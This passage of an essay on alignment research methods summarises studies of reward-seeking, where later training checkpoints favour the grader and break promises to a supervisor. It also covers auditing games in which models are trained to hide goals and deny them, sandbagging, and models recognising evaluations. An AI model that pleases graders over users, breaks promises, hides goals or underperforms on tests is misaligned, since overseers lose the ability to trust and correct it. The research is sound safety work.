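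One of the organisers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised as an exception, replied that the dismissal was unfair. The organiser argued that demonstrations of models misbehaving may not be deep science, but they have probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays. Ordinary experiments on neural networks could also supply facts that a theory of deep learning will need. And theory may arrive too late or never deliver, which would leave only the mainstream methods. The researcher Adam Shai added that people who think the mainstream is wrong should show it in a concrete experiment or do the work better themselves. Shai's reason was partly that people are easily fooled by a beautiful idea they never have to test.

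Others defended parts of Wentworth's case. One commenter agreed that mainstream work was valuable but thought an additional researcher would do more good in theory because it was much more neglected. Another said that any approach that ignores certain known obstacles will fail, and that most people in the field do not understand these obstacles even after an explanation.

Shai's reply seems the strongest, because theoretical work does worse than mainstream work on nearly all of the five questions. Theoretical work has no shared score, no outside users and often nothing to run. A separate community of theorists would have to rely on its members' own sense of whether they were making progress. That may be unavoidable if the important problems are the ones without measurements, but the theorists would have even fewer ways to find out that they were mistaken.

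### A test of whether training teaches models to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. These look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so developers cannot tell which one the model has learned by observing it during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. In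 the other version the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of answers that use the first way, the measure is

R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A model that follows users gets a negative score, one that follows the grader gets a positive score, and one that ignores both gets a score of about zero. The researchers put the information into training documents because a capable model that reads such a claim in its prompt may treat it as a test.

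They applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, none of which had the safety training that normally follows. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style questions, six pairs of authorities (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law) and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The balance between the other authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

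The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

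| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The worrying column is the one for a grader that rewards honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one under that condition, so anyone who tested only that condition would have concluded that further training had made the model more honest. The gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test that gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

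The evidence comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the upward trend in coding style was strong on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two. To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one known authority and checked whether the measure identified it. It did for the grader and for OpenAI's leadership, but on three of the four tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is possible. They also had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a finding of no effect on a new model would be hard to interpret.

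Frontier models also often suspect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Evidence that the difference is smaller

Ordinary machine learning can't measure its goals directly either. FID measures how closely generated images resemble a reference set of photographs, not whether people like them. DINOv3's accuracy on ImageNet kept rising during training while the model got worse at outlining objects. Metric learning had about as good a way of scoring methods as any field in the table, but researchers still copied a faulty baseline for years.

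The two alignment booms got fair tests quickly. Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders about a year and a half after the paper that started that boom. It found that a simple probe detects harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders do, and the test didn't require superintelligence.

Predicting how larger, future systems will behave is a familiar problem too. HybridNorm helped a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, but a transformer with 3 billion weights failed to train with it. That failure was obvious and wasted only some computing time. If an alignment method stops working in a larger model, people may not notice, or may find out only through the harm that results.

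Researchers can partly measure how a system reacts to testing, as Højmark and colleagues did. But that team could access and retrain unreleased checkpoints, which an outside critic cannot do. Musgrave and colleagues needed only public photographs and ordinary networks to correct claims in metric learning. So alignment is no worse off than neighbouring fields on shared scores and proxies, but it is clearly worse off on outside users and on systems that react to testing.

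### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers who audit a real model have no answer key, so they cannot know what they missed. An auditing game provides one, because a red team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is.

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, with four blue teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt its target on a public model and describe the recipe:

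1. The model trains on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places or for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
2. It then trains to exploit most of these biases. The researchers hold a few back, to check whether the model has learned the general goal of pleasing reward models.
3. Finally, it trains to deny all this under questioning.

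Three of the four teams in the original game found the hidden goal. Each human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes AI agents that play instead. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so they may do worse on a new one.

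The replication shows how much the results depend on details. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a description of an oddly behaving assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the rebuilt model once it had been trained to hide its goal. An autoencoder latent responded when the model exploited a bias, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game to test whether this would have helped anyone.

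Auditors have done worse in other games. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during a test. The red team produced two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and gave some of them distracting habits such as double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

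A team that called every model honest would have scored three out of five. But with only five models, someone flipping a coin for each would get two or fewer right half the time. The result shows that these auditors could not reliably find sandbagging, though it is very weak evidence of how often auditors in general would fail.

More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model in this game on a single correct answer from the test it was failing restored its full performance. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on theirs, which underperform unless a password appears.

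To get larger numbers, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

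| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target. They helped in individual cases, such as raising detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but several other tools did better in that case. This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, where interpretability tools were key. The results may differ because Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on the target's own activations and data, while AuditBench used a general-purpose one.

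Sheshadri and colleagues also identified a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool reveals relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it. In one case, latents for competitive programming problem formats suggested that the target model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Pushing the target model towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have.

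### What planted goals cannot show

The agents' success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the behaviour had been put into the model. Averaged over all tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools scored below plain chat. The developers conclude that nobody knows which type most resembles a future model with a goal of its own.

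In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a model is trained affects how easily interpretability tools can read it. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often, so that any difference in detection would come from the method. The tools still did much better on some models than on others, and no method consistently produced models that were easier to read. Models that picked up the quirk during a stage of their normal training were often harder to read than models that received it afterwards, which is the usual way to make such test models. Models that learned it by imitating another model were generally much harder. These models had about a billion weights and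 harmless quirks, so the size of the effect may differ in large models, but the result casts doubt on tools that have succeeded only on models that are easy to read.

Some models may barely show the behaviours planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. When a prompt called for the hidden behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Seven of the 13 passed. If an auditor finds no hidden behaviour in a model that failed, there may have been little to find, though the comparison with Qwen3-14B suggests that the 13 were AuditBench's smaller models and not the ones behind its main results.

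AuditBench also tells the agent that there is something to find and does not penalise wrong guesses. In a real audit the model may have no hidden goal, and an auditor who raises many suspicions about every model is not much use. The UK game did include honest models, and most of the errors were false accusations.

No one knows whether the planted examples make detection look easier or harder than it is. Two groups suspect opposite answers, and each could be right about its own models. Sheshadri and colleagues think their narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues think deliberate training may make sandbagging harder to find than when it arises by accident, because the trained model never reasons about it in writing.

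*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. It therefore also tests explanations of language models' ordinary behaviour, by changing something and checking whether the model's answer changes. The model's actual response is the ground truth, so this test needs no planted behaviour. It works only for behaviour that the model will show during the experiment.
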